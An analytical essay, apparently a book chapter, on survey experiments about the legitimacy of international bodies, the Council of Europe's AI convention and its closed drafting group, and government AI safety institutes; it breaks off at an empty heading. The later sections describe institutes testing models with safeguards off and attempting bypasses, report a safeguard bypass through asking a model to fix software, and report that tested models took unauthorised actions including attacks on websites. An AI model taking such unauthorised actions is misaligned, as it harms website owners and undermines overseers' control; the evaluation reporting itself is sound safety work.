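An ordinary poll can show that people who think an international body is secretive also have little confidence in it, but not which belief came first, because people who dislike a body for other reasons may assume the worst about its procedures. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same body and then ask everyone the same question. The groups are alike on average, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance comes from the descriptions.

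In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) told one group of people that the United Nations discusses military conflicts in public meetings. This group then rated their confidence in the UN from 0 to 10, while a control group gave a rating without reading the description. If the first group had averaged 5.4 and the control group 5.0, for instance, the effect of the description would have been 0.4 points.

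A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a book chapter by Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, reports one from May 2019 with 2,044 people in Germany and 2,048 in the United States. Each person saw four pairs of invented organisations, chose one from each pair and rated their confidence in both from 1 to 9. The features came at random from a fixed list, so a pair might look like this:

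| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Power over member countries | Limited | Extensive |
| Purpose | Ensure peace and security | Promote free trade |
| Information about its decision-making | Confidential | Public |
| Who has a say | Citizens | Only the powerful countries |
| Who benefits from its decisions | All countries equally | Some countries more than others |
| Important problems it solves | Few | Most |

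Someone who picks A may like the idea of citizens having a say, or may just want an organisation with little power, and one choice can't show which. Over thousands of ratings, though, the organisations that give citizens a say are no more likely than the others to be weak, secretive or effective. The researchers can therefore measure the effect of this feature by taking the average rating of all the organisations in which citizens have a say and subtracting the average for those in which only powerful countries do.

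### Taking a seat away

*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three experiments about civil society organisations in the UN climate negotiations. The participants were an international group recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were not a representative sample of any country.

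In Gampfer (2013), *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, participants filled a five-person national delegation from a list of government agencies and civil society organisations. Most chose two or three of each. Some had been told beforehand that the talks should be transparent and representative, and others that the talks should produce an effective outcome, but this made no difference to their choices. People seem to want civil society organisations in national delegations, but the experiment gives little idea why. Some participants may just have spread their choices across a mixed list.

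Bernauer and Gampfer then showed people a delegation whose members had already been chosen. One group saw only officials, while the other also saw an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings of how transparent, representative and effective the negotiations would be. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups and scientists about the same as officials. If that holds more widely, the leaders of the Security and Prosperity Partnership chose the outsiders least likely to increase public support when they gave an advisory council only to companies.

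The results were very different when people learned that a delegation's membership would change. Some participants rated a delegation that included civil society, then learned that it would contain only officials from the following year. Their ratings of its transparency, representation and effectiveness fell sharply. Ratings rose substantially among people who started with an officials-only delegation and learned that civil society would join it.

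So a body may lose more public acceptance by removing groups than by never having admitted them. This would help explain why closed bodies can go unchallenged for decades, and it gives governments an awkward incentive to keep outsiders out from the start. But the same people gave ratings before and after an announcement, so they could probably guess what the researchers wanted to know. Some may have given the answer they thought was expected, so the real effect could be smaller.

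Sceptics, as Bernauer and Gampfer note, object to involving civil society organisations because they are not accountable to voters and often represent narrow interests. The participants mostly didn't share this worry, except about business. Their approval of involving these organisations is evidence of sociological legitimacy, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' normative objection.

### Participation, openness and results

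The conjoint experiment allows a direct comparison between participation and other features. The table shows how confidence changes, on the scale from 1 to 9, when an organisation fits the second description instead of the first.

| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Only powerful countries have a say → citizens have a say | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Decision-making is confidential → public | +0.46 | +0.46 |
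| Benefits some countries more → benefits all equally | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| Solves few important problems → solves most | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Limited power over members → extensive power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Participation has the largest effect in both countries, ahead of openness and well ahead of results. Exclusion therefore seems to reduce public acceptance, but the comparison changes two things at once, bringing citizens in and ending the dominance of a few powerful governments. Many closed bodies give every member government an equal say, at least formally, and the Basel Committee decides by consensus. Leaving citizens out of such a body would probably reduce public acceptance less than the table suggests.

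The phrase "citizens have a say" is also vague. It could mean a referendum, an elected assembly or a comment form on a website, and people probably imagined the version they liked best. None of the options people were given mentioned a legislature.

The effects are moderate. Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted that Germans would rate an organisation with every unpopular feature about 4.2 and one with every popular feature about 5.9. For Americans, the predicted ratings were about 4.3 and 6. Even the least popular design would therefore score only a little below the middle of the scale. An organisation's purpose also mattered. Americans had 0.31 points less confidence in an organisation that fought climate change than in one that ensured peace and security, and Germans had 0.40 points less confidence in one that promoted free trade.

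Dellmuth and colleagues found a different ranking in their 2019 study. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. Some groups each read one favourable statement about the body, while others read none. Averaged over the three cases, confidence rose by 0.53 points on a 0-to-10 scale when people read that the body was good for democracy inside countries. It rose by 0.46 for efficient decisions, 0.43 for public meetings, 0.38 for benefits that countries shared equally, 0.37 for solving problems and 0.26 for an equal say in decisions. The largest effect roughly equalled the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF among people who had read no statement.

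The statement about an equal say is the closest of these to participation, and it had the smallest effect, whereas participation had the largest effect in the conjoint experiment. The baselines may explain much of this difference. Respondents in 2016 read either good news or nothing. The conjoint experiment described some organisations as run by powerful countries alone, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. The two studies agree much better on transparency, with openness raising confidence by a little under half a point in both, although the scales are not identical.

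The averages combine fields with very different results. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a statistically significant effect. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two statements about democracy did (public meetings and benefits for domestic democracy). For climate change, none did. Splitting the sample by field makes a real effect harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't prove that people were indifferent. Still, the climate result fits Bernauer and Gampfer's finding that describing who sits in a climate delegation barely changed people's opinions.

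### Leaving out the legislature

Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, studied something closer to the exclusion that caused trouble in Washington and Brussels. In February 2016 they surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" that closely resembled the real negotiations. They told some people that the conference's decisions would take effect only after the national legislature had approved them, and others that the decisions would take effect automatically. They also varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority vote. They then asked whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

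Removing the legislature made no significant difference on average to people's opinion of the conference in either country, even in combination with majority voting. People had understood what they read, since those in both countries who learned that decisions were automatic said that their country had less control over climate policy. The published version, *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2018), suggests that there may be room to give such bodies more authority as long as their procedures and results are good.

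That conclusion is a little too strong, because the margins of error were wide. The data were compatible with a difference of up to 13 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Germany between today's arrangement and one with majority voting and no legislative approval, measured by the share of respondents who fully agreed that the conference served an important role. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of five points, which would matter in politics.

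The working paper also found that giving the conference more authority made it seem more legitimate to people interested in international politics. This finding deserves less weight because the abstract of the published version mentions only the average result.

The conjoint experiment did find that organisations with "extensive power" over members lost about 0.2 points, but those with "some power" lost nothing. People may react more to a blunt statement about power than to the procedure that creates it. If so, a government could bypass its legislature without much public reaction until somebody described the result as a foreign body running the country, roughly as Patrick McHenry did when he complained about "global bureaucrats in foreign lands".

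### When somebody complains

The respondents in these experiments read about a body's procedures without hearing anyone object to them. In practice an excluded group usually complains, and its complaint may do more harm than the exclusion. Dellmuth and Tallberg measured the effect of such messages in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*. In January 2015 they surveyed 3,270 people in the United Kingdom, 3,268 in Germany and 3,135 in the United States about the UN, the IMF, the World Trade Organization and either the EU or NAFTA. People read that civil society organisations, governments or the body itself had praised or criticised the body for how democratic it was or how well it solved problems.

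Criticism lowered confidence by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and praise raised it by 0.24. Whether a message concerned democracy or results made practically no difference. The source of the message mattered more. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.36 points, while a body's praise of itself had no significant effect. A closed body is therefore unlikely to win acceptance through its own publicity, and the groups it has excluded are among those whose praise would help it most.

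Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that criticism works better than praise. The evidence is thin, because the two effects, 0.28 and 0.24, are very close, and praise had the larger effect when the messages came from civil society organisations and governments. They showed convincingly that people who read criticism ended up with less confidence than people who read praise, but that would be true even if both messages were equally strong.

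Criticism from a government persuaded only people who identified with a party in that government, and it was more persuasive the more they trusted the government. Messages about NAFTA's procedures or performance had no significant effect on Americans. The small sample of about 800 people may explain this, but opinions about NAFTA may also have been too settled to shift. Disputes over NAFTA had carried over to the Partnership, so the Partnership's critics may have been reminding people of a dislike they already had.

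Exclusion could thus reduce public acceptance either because people dislike it when they learn of it or because excluded groups attack the body and persuade others. The experiments support both, but no participant decided to attack a body because it had excluded them. The evidence that exclusion leads to such attacks comes from cases such as Marcy Kaptur's speech to the House about unanswered inquiries.

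### How far the results can be trusted

Most people know very little about how international bodies make decisions, so they are easy to influence in an experiment, where they read one fact and no competing information. Dellmuth and colleagues argue that effects outside the laboratory are probably larger, because people hear about a real body repeatedly. That seems plausible for a body that is constantly in the news. People will never hear the fact about most other bodies, so it will have no effect.

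Respondents have no prior opinions of invented organisations, so researchers can vary one feature and hold the rest constant, but real organisations have histories that may also affect how people judge them. In the conjoint study, only about two thirds of the Americans and just over half of the Germans passed a simple attention check, and the main results come only from those who did. These respondents may care more than others about how institutions work.

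The experiments also recorded ratings rather than actions, so confidence half a point lower doesn't show that anyone would join a protest, change their vote or stop obeying a rule. Averages can hide a small minority that cares intensely, too. Such a minority can flood legislators with messages while everyone else is indifferent, which is why ACTA's opponents didn't need to persuade the average European.

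Some evidence comes from the behaviour of governments rather than the public. Across 178 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2011, countries were more likely to ratify those that gave non-state groups more access to members' meetings. This held after controlling for other features of the agreements and countries, but governments may open the meetings of agreements they already expect to be popular.

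Germany and the United States appear in almost all the survey experiments. The Philippines and South Africa are useful exceptions, but researchers surveyed them online when only about 40 per cent of Filipinos and 50 per cent of South Africans used the internet. The project behind Anderson and colleagues' study also included representative surveys in Brazil, China and India, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Results from rich democracies may not apply in countries where people have less reason to see their government as their representative abroad.

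### Public opinion on overseeing AI

Surveys on AI have mostly asked whether people want regulation and whom they trust to provide it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, is probably the largest, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international laws to play a part.

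The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A body that people saw as an arm of Washington or Beijing would therefore be at a disadvantage in much of the world. The EU is the only one of the three in which many governments decide together, and it has an elected parliament, but these results don't show that either feature explains its lead, because several of the 25 countries are EU members and people may simply like its reputation for strict rules.

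Neither survey tests exclusion. Respondents didn't compare an open AI body with a closed one, or an inclusive body with an effective one, so their answers can't show which of these qualities would change their minds. We can only guess from the experiments on other bodies. If people think of frontier AI as a security problem, they may care about openness more than efficiency, as they did for the UN's work on military conflict. Openness would be difficult for a body whose inspectors handle secrets about dangerous models.

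A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe the same international AI inspectorate to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that national parliaments had approved it and the other that officials had set it up among themselves. They could then show half of each group a complaint from a legislator, to see whether people mind parliaments being excluded or only mind once somebody objects.

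## The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence

The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU and includes Norway, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Civil society organisations had a place in the talks from the start, but in early 2023 governments moved the drafting into a group that excluded them. Bernauer and Gampfer's experiments suggest that people mind such a loss of access more than a process that was closed all along.

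The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law obliges states to make sure that AI is compatible with existing human rights, but creates no new ones. If a city used an AI system to decide who gets social housing, it would have to assess how the system might affect applicants' rights. The state would have to ensure that rejected applicants could find out about the system and challenge the decision before a competent authority. States must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

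### Who took part

In 2019 the Council's ministers asked a temporary committee whether a treaty was feasible. That committee recommended a binding treaty, and in January 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to write it. The negotiators represented the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The 11 were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part.

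*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025) gives a detailed account of the convention's negotiation, based partly on seven interviews. Only one interviewee spoke for civil society and one for business, so some of the account depends on very few people. Hoxtell concludes that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, although only the Council of Europe's member states could vote. The negotiators knew that an AI treaty without the United States would be worth much less.

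The committee also admitted 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry, including Microsoft, Meta and the International Chamber of Commerce. They could speak at its full meetings and comment on drafts, but could not vote. Their presence therefore added throughput legitimacy rather than input legitimacy.

### The closed drafting group

In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a drafting group open only to potential signatories, so that governments' positions would not become public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the report's claim that the committee never formally decided to create such a group. The Council's secretariat, under US pressure, had allegedly recorded the proposal in the minutes as if it had been agreed. That claim comes from anonymous sources, but Hoxtell's interviews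 confirm that the closed group existed.

The United Kingdom and some EU countries also wanted confidentiality. The European Commission had initially preferred to draft with civil society present, but conceded. Officials told Hoxtell that a group made up only of states would work faster and speak more candidly, because leaks had been complicating the talks.

ACTA's negotiators had defended secrecy in much the same way, but the argument is weaker for a human rights treaty. A government that wants its intelligence agencies exempt from human rights rules has less justification for hiding this from its citizens than a trade negotiator has for hiding a concession. Closing the group didn't stop the leaks either. In June, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) was still reporting on US pressure to weaken the text.

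Civil society organisations criticised the exclusion but kept attending the full meetings and could still comment on drafts. But they had little time to respond, and they often had to repeat their written comments aloud to make sure they were noticed. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so organisations could not consult their own members about them. Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation with observer status, published comments in April 2023 that were "based solely on public documents" (*First thoughts on the revised zero draft*, 2023).

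The public could follow the drafting of this treaty much better than that of ACTA. The Council published drafts in February, July and December 2023. A careful reader could see what had changed, though generally not which government had asked for the change.

### Companies and national security

The two main disputes were whether the convention would bind governments to regulate private companies and whether it would cover national security. The committee's chair proposed a first text, the "zero draft", in June 2022. Statewatch read it as applying only to AI operated by the public sector. An EU document reproduced by EU Monitor describes it as containing principles for all AI systems, plus additional measures for the public sector. The EU's reading is probably better, because it fits the revised draft of January 2023.

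The table compares the summary of that revised draft in *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* with the final text from the Council of Europe (2024).

| Subject | Revised draft, January 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Covered | Covered, along with companies acting on their behalf |
| Other companies | Covered on the same terms | States must address the risks, but may do so by other means than the convention's rules |
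| National defence | Excluded | Excluded |
| National security | No separate exclusion | States need not apply the convention, on the understanding that they respect international law |
| Systems still in development | Covered | Excluded until available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The United States insisted from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for government use of AI. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration had little power to regulate companies on its own. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but allow states to exempt them. This would have matched the EU's AI Act, which was then nearing completion. In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty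 that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

The compromise lets each state choose how to address the risks, provided it declares its choice. One country might apply the convention's principles to a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, while another might rely on its existing consumer law. The second country must still address the risks, but the convention places few limits on how it does so.

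The two sides swapped roles on national security, which US officials wanted the convention to cover, partly because it would be open to any government. They feared that a state with a poor human rights record could join and then excuse its surveillance as a security matter. The EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility and had just kept it out of the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention, and the United States eventually accepted the exemption.

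### What the exclusion changed

The order of events suggests that the closed group was responsible for two changes to the draft. In January 2023, the draft treated companies like governments and had no separate exemption for national security. By the time the group finished, both points had changed, against the wishes of the excluded organisations.

But the governments' own interests explain both changes quite well. The United States, which had asked for the closed drafting group, got its way on the treatment of companies but lost on national security to the Commission, which had first favoured open drafting. If confidentiality had simply helped the government that wanted it, the United States should have done better.

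The excluded organisations knew about these disputes. While governments were still negotiating, more than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter demanding equal treatment of companies and no blanket exemption for security. CAIDP, a policy research group that joined the campaign, quotes the letter's warning against a "hollowed-out Convention". But the signatories could not refuse a budget, a vote or a ratification, and joining the drafting group would not have given them any of those powers.

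The US Congress was not at the negotiations either, but it had much more influence. US negotiators could promise only what existing law allowed, and their partners had to accept that limit or go ahead without the United States. This again fits Putnam's model.

Civil society organisations had more influence on issues that governments cared less about. Hoxtell credits them with securing the duty to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the wording that security activities must respect international law. Exclusion probably prevented further gains of this kind, because a specialist who sees a badly worded clause on the day someone proposes it has a better chance of changing it than one who sees it months later. But this is a guess, since no published record shows which clauses would have been different.

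The closed group also excluded companies, unlike the Security and Prosperity Partnership, which gave them an advisory council. Companies seem to have minded much less than the others who were excluded. US companies expected no new duties from the treaty, and companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Company attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Exclusion affected companies very differently from the others because many governments already held the companies' main positions.

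### Parliaments and the convention

Before negotiations began, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments, called for a binding treaty that covered private actors. The governments sent it their finished draft in March 2024. In its opinion on the draft, PACE warmly welcomed the text but repeated that it should cover private actors.

The opinion could not block or amend the convention. It also came after the negotiators had settled their hardest dispute, and ministers were unlikely to reopen that dispute for an advisory body. On 17 May they adopted the convention with the compromise on companies intact, so the Assembly did not get its main demand.

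The European Parliament had a veto over the convention because it overlaps with the AI Act. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. MEPs had little reason to reject the convention as they had rejected ACTA. The EU intends to carry it out through the AI Act and other existing law, and Parliament had already amended the AI Act in detail. A rejection would have embarrassed the Commission without making the rules for companies in Europe stricter.

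The closed drafting attracted some attention in the US Congress. A letter from House members, published by Sara Jacobs's office, cited Euractiv's report on the exclusion and urged the US delegation to promote the Biden administration's domestic AI priorities. The letter did not lead to anything like the House vote against the Security and Prosperity Partnership.

Business lobbyists also made a procedural argument. In January 2024 SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, warned the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, against handing regulatory authority to an "unelected European body" (*Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter*, 2024). The letter's main request was to keep binding rules for private industry out of the treaty. The complaint about elections made a request on behalf of companies sound like a defence of democracy, but it is not very convincing, since the convention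 can't bind the United States until the United States ratifies it.

### Signed by many, ratified by one

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. At least eight more followed, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. Uruguay signed in September 2025, but none of the four other Latin American countries that had helped negotiate the text had signed by then.

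Signing the convention mainly expresses support. International law also obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but its principles are vague, so this obligation is difficult to breach. Five signatories, including three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it enters into force. By September 2026 only the EU had done so, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council and signed on behalf of its own 27 members, so the three ratifications will probably have to come from the 19 Council members outside the EU.

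The table counts the months from the committee's first full meeting.

| Step | Date | Months since first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| First full meeting | April 2022 | 0 |
| Negotiators complete the text | March 2024 | 23 |
| Ministers adopt it | May 2024 | 25 |
| Opening for signature | September 2024 | 29 |
| Still not in force | September 2026 | 53 |
| Earliest entry into force if the missing ratifications all came in December 2026 | April 2027 | 60 |

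The last row allows for the waiting period of at least three months after the final ratification needed.

Serious bargaining took only about a year of this time. In August 2022 the Commission told EU governments to stop engaging in the talks until it had a mandate to negotiate for them. It received the mandate that November, and serious negotiations began the following spring. Drafting in a closed group may have saved some time during that year. Ratification has already taken twice as long, and keeping observers out of the drafting did not speed it up.

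Portfolio, drawing on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests several reasons for the delay. Governments get much of the credit for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, whereas ratification may require a vote in parliament, a legal review or new laws. Governments may also hesitate to accept international monitoring of an industry they consider strategic. There is no sign that resentment over the drafting group has slowed ratification. The excluded organisations wanted stricter duties for more actors, which a treaty that never takes effect would not provide.

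The US signature now seems too little to justify the concession on companies. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify the convention. The negotiators weakened the text partly to attract a government that left office four months after signing. They knew that an election was due in 2024, though they could not have known its result.

### What the conference of parties can do

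Once the convention is in force, the states that have ratified it will meet as a conference of parties. They must report to the conference on what they have done to apply the convention. The conference can discuss how to interpret the convention, recommend improvements, consider amendments and hold public hearings. It is not a court and can't fine states or inspect companies.

The conference's procedures are not yet settled, so the first states to ratify will have unusual influence over them. They could give civil society organisations regular access to meetings and publish the states' reports, or they could do very little. Hoxtell thinks that a demanding standard might deter new members, which is a fair worry for a treaty with a single ratification. But if the standard is weak and the conference is also closed, civil society organisations will find it hard to tell whether a government's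 "other measures" for companies exist in practice.

### How far it reaches frontier AI

The convention applies to frontier models in the same way as to any other AI system. If a tax office used a frontier model to choose whom to audit, the office would have to assess the effects on people's rights and give them a way to complain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no provision in the convention specifically about the capabilities of general-purpose models. It concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty specific to such models.

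A developer therefore has no duty under the convention to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release or to let foreign inspectors examine it. The exemption for unreleased systems widens this gap, because some of the most capable models operate inside companies for months before anyone else can use them. The exemption does not extend to risky testing, so the convention might still cover some of these cases, but each state would apply that rule to its own companies. Governments may also exempt their intelligence agencies' use of frontier models.

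In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent was not acting for a public authority, so even if the United States had ratified the convention, it could have chosen its own measures for private companies like OpenAI. The convention also sets no deadline for telling another government about an incident, so it would not have required OpenAI to warn Australia any sooner.

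## The network of government AI safety institutes

Several companies voluntarily let governments test their frontier models before release, though the Council of Europe's convention doesn't require anyone to test them. Government AI safety institutes, most of which date from 2023 or 2024, run the tests. Nine countries and the EU coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institute network). The network has no treaty, and no legislature voted on it.

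### How an institute tests a model

The UK opened its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is not a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model or forbid its release. Developers give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

A company about to release a model may let the institute use it over the internet, perhaps with some safeguards switched off so that testers can see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Specialists might tell the model to break into a practice computer network or ask it for help with a dangerous biology experiment. Others try to bypass the safeguards. The institute sends its findings to the company, which may fix a weakness before release, and informs the government. The institute then decides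 what to publish, and normally holds back anything that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets.

The institute does publish some embarrassing results. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr (2026), it announced in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during tests, including attacks on websites.

The company decides what to do after a bad result. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee how they would respond if the institute or the British intelligence services warned them about a model (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). OpenAI said it could stop the model's training or release, and Anthropic said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Both said they could not always switch off a model that another company was hosting. These are promises,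 and each company would decide for itself what counted as convincing.

### The network and its third joint test

The institutes' network first met in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "safety" from its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The UK became coordinator at the same meeting, and the network does not appear to have a permanent secretariat.

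Members have run three joint testing exercises. The third tested AI agents, mainly to find out how to test them properly. The network first released the results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the exercise.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, a large closed one and a smaller one that anybody can download, worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave out the password or ask the user what to do.

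Human reviewers judged that the larger model behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because reviewers also failed agents that couldn't operate the software needed for a harmless task. This happened in around 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English.

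The exercise also tested whether AI models could replace the human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. On average, the two models used as judges disagreed with the humans on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and they were usually more lenient. In one case, the judges classed a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In a second part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two downloadable models on hacking puzzles. Doubling the amount of text the models could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. Technical faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the failed puzzles, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

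Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, so at least one poorer country helped design the test as well as translate it. But the report names no participant from the United States, where most frontier developers are, and identifies none of the models. Four of the six models were downloadable, so the institutes didn't have to ask companies for early access to them. The exercise showed that the institutes can work together on models they already have, which is easier than getting early access to new ones.

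### Who can question the institutes

The table covers five of the members.

| Institute | How it began | Who pays | Legislators who can question it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | UK government | House of Commons Business and Trade Committee | Selected test results, testing software, research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | Congress, through the department's budget | House science committee, Senate commerce committee | Testing guidelines, some test results |
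| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, with powers under the AI Act | EU budget | European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees | Guidance for developers |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Ministerial decision, 2024 | Canadian government | House of Commons industry committee | Research, advice on testing |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024, later given a basis in the AI Basic Act | Science ministry | National Assembly's science committee | Research, joint test results |

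The most important exception is the EU, whose AI Act lets the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model and fine a developer that refuses. The European Parliament amended and passed the Act, which gives the Commission's AI Office input legitimacy that the UK institute lacks. Ministers could set up the UK institute quickly because they needed no new law, but this left it with no right to see a model.

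Funding is less of a problem. The UK government allotted its institute £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr. Canada is spending 50 million Canadian dollars to expand its own institute, according to ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

A committee's right to question an institute is only useful if the institute agrees to meet it. After the UK government reorganised its departments in July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee took over scrutiny of the new department responsible for science and technology. It asked to meet the UK institute that month and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament would not be sitting. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter of 7 September,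 *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). The delay was a poor way to treat the main committee that could hold the institute to account, but it doesn't show that the institute was hiding anything about safety, because the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

### What outsiders can see of the network

The network's technical work is fairly open. After the San Diego meeting, it released principles its members had agreed on, such as that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists points members had not settled, including how much evaluators should disclose. In July 2026, members met in Seoul with industry leaders and civil society organisations present, and completed their first guidance document for outside evaluators (UK AISI's *International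 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

It is much harder to find out how the network runs itself, because it does not appear to publish agendas, minutes, a voting rule or criteria for admitting new members. An outsider can read that members agreed to drop "safety" from the name, but not who proposed the change or whether anyone objected. Researchers and civil society organisations can attend some events, which adds to throughput legitimacy, but they have no seat. Governments outside the network can use its guidance without helping to write it, much as most countries once adopted the Basel rules.

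The network's lack of openness matters less than it did in Basel because the network's guidance is not binding. A developer in Brazil, for example, can ignore its advice on scoring a test. The lack of openness will be harder to defend if governments base commitments on the network's work, as they did in the Paris Call, a 2026 declaration.

### The directive of June 2026

The United States belongs to the network but also controls most of what the other members want to test. It used that control twice in 2026, first against foreign users in general and then against the UK institute.

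On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, it switched off both models for all users for 18 days. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Its wording would also have covered the British officials who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department issued the order under export control law, in the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

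The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read some software and fix the flaws. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that rival models could find them too. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, gave the administration's side, saying that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety and that officials had acted reluctantly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Both sides had an interest in their own account, and outsiders had little evidence with which to check either.

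Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them.

Meanwhile the administration had started making requests instead of issuing orders. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Sacks now warned that restricting access to the best US models could undermine the president's own strategy (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that a White House official later insisted companies' participation was "voluntary". Formally it was, but companies had good reason to agree after seeing Anthropic lose two products.

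### The block on the UK institute

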